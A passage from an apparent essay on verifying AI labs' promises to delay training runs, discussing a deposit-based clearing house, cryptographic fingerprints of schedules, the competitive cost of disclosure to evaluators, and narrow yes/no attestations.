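A clearing house could also hold the planned start date of each lab's next large run, deposited months ahead. If a lab later announced a delay, the clearing house would open the deposit and confirm whether the date had moved. A lab that didn't trust the clearing house could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its schedule, a short code that doesn't reveal the schedule but would no longer match if the lab changed it. If Anthropic had done this in the summer of 2026, the argument over whether its November date was ever real would have been much shorter.

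Labs could deposit unrealistically early dates so that every ordinary slip looked like a sacrifice. A record of several deposits would reveal this, and a lab that always missed its dates would stop getting credit for doing so. Security is a harder problem, because a collection of every lab's worst findings would attract spies and criminals. The clearing house should therefore hold as little technical detail as it can.

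### What proof gives away

Every method of checking exposes something a competitor could use. McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says revealing exactly what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. His argument is reasonable, since rivals would want to copy the techniques that doubled Anthropic's pace. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because outsiders can't tell whether the redactions also hide anything embarrassing.

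Redaction hides a lab's methods better than it hides the lab's competitive position. Even with most of the evidence removed, competitors learned that Anthropic had several unreleased models and was improving them about twice as fast as before. OpenAI also gave away competitive information when it published its perplexity scores, a kind of data that labs usually treat as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In a close race, such information could make a rival speed up instead of holding back.

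Gan's calculation leaves out this loss because its monitoring costs cover only resources such as inspectors and equipment. The omission matters because doubling the cost of monitoring in the example is enough to prevent any agreement, and a company's secrets could easily be worth more than the inspectors' wages.

Labs can disclose less confidential information by having evaluators answer only narrow questions. An evaluator with full access might publish only whether a lab had started any pretraining run above an agreed size between two dates. Competitors would learn whether the lab had kept its word, but nothing about its methods or test scores. The evaluator could also report whether the lab had started any large reinforcement learning runs, and whether the chips and data for the postponed run had been ready on the original date.

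A lab will find it harder to discreetly confirm why it delayed a model when the reason is a finished model's dangerous skills, as with Astra. Anthropic can more easily confirm the reason for its November delay because the model it postponed doesn't exist yet and has no capabilities to reveal.
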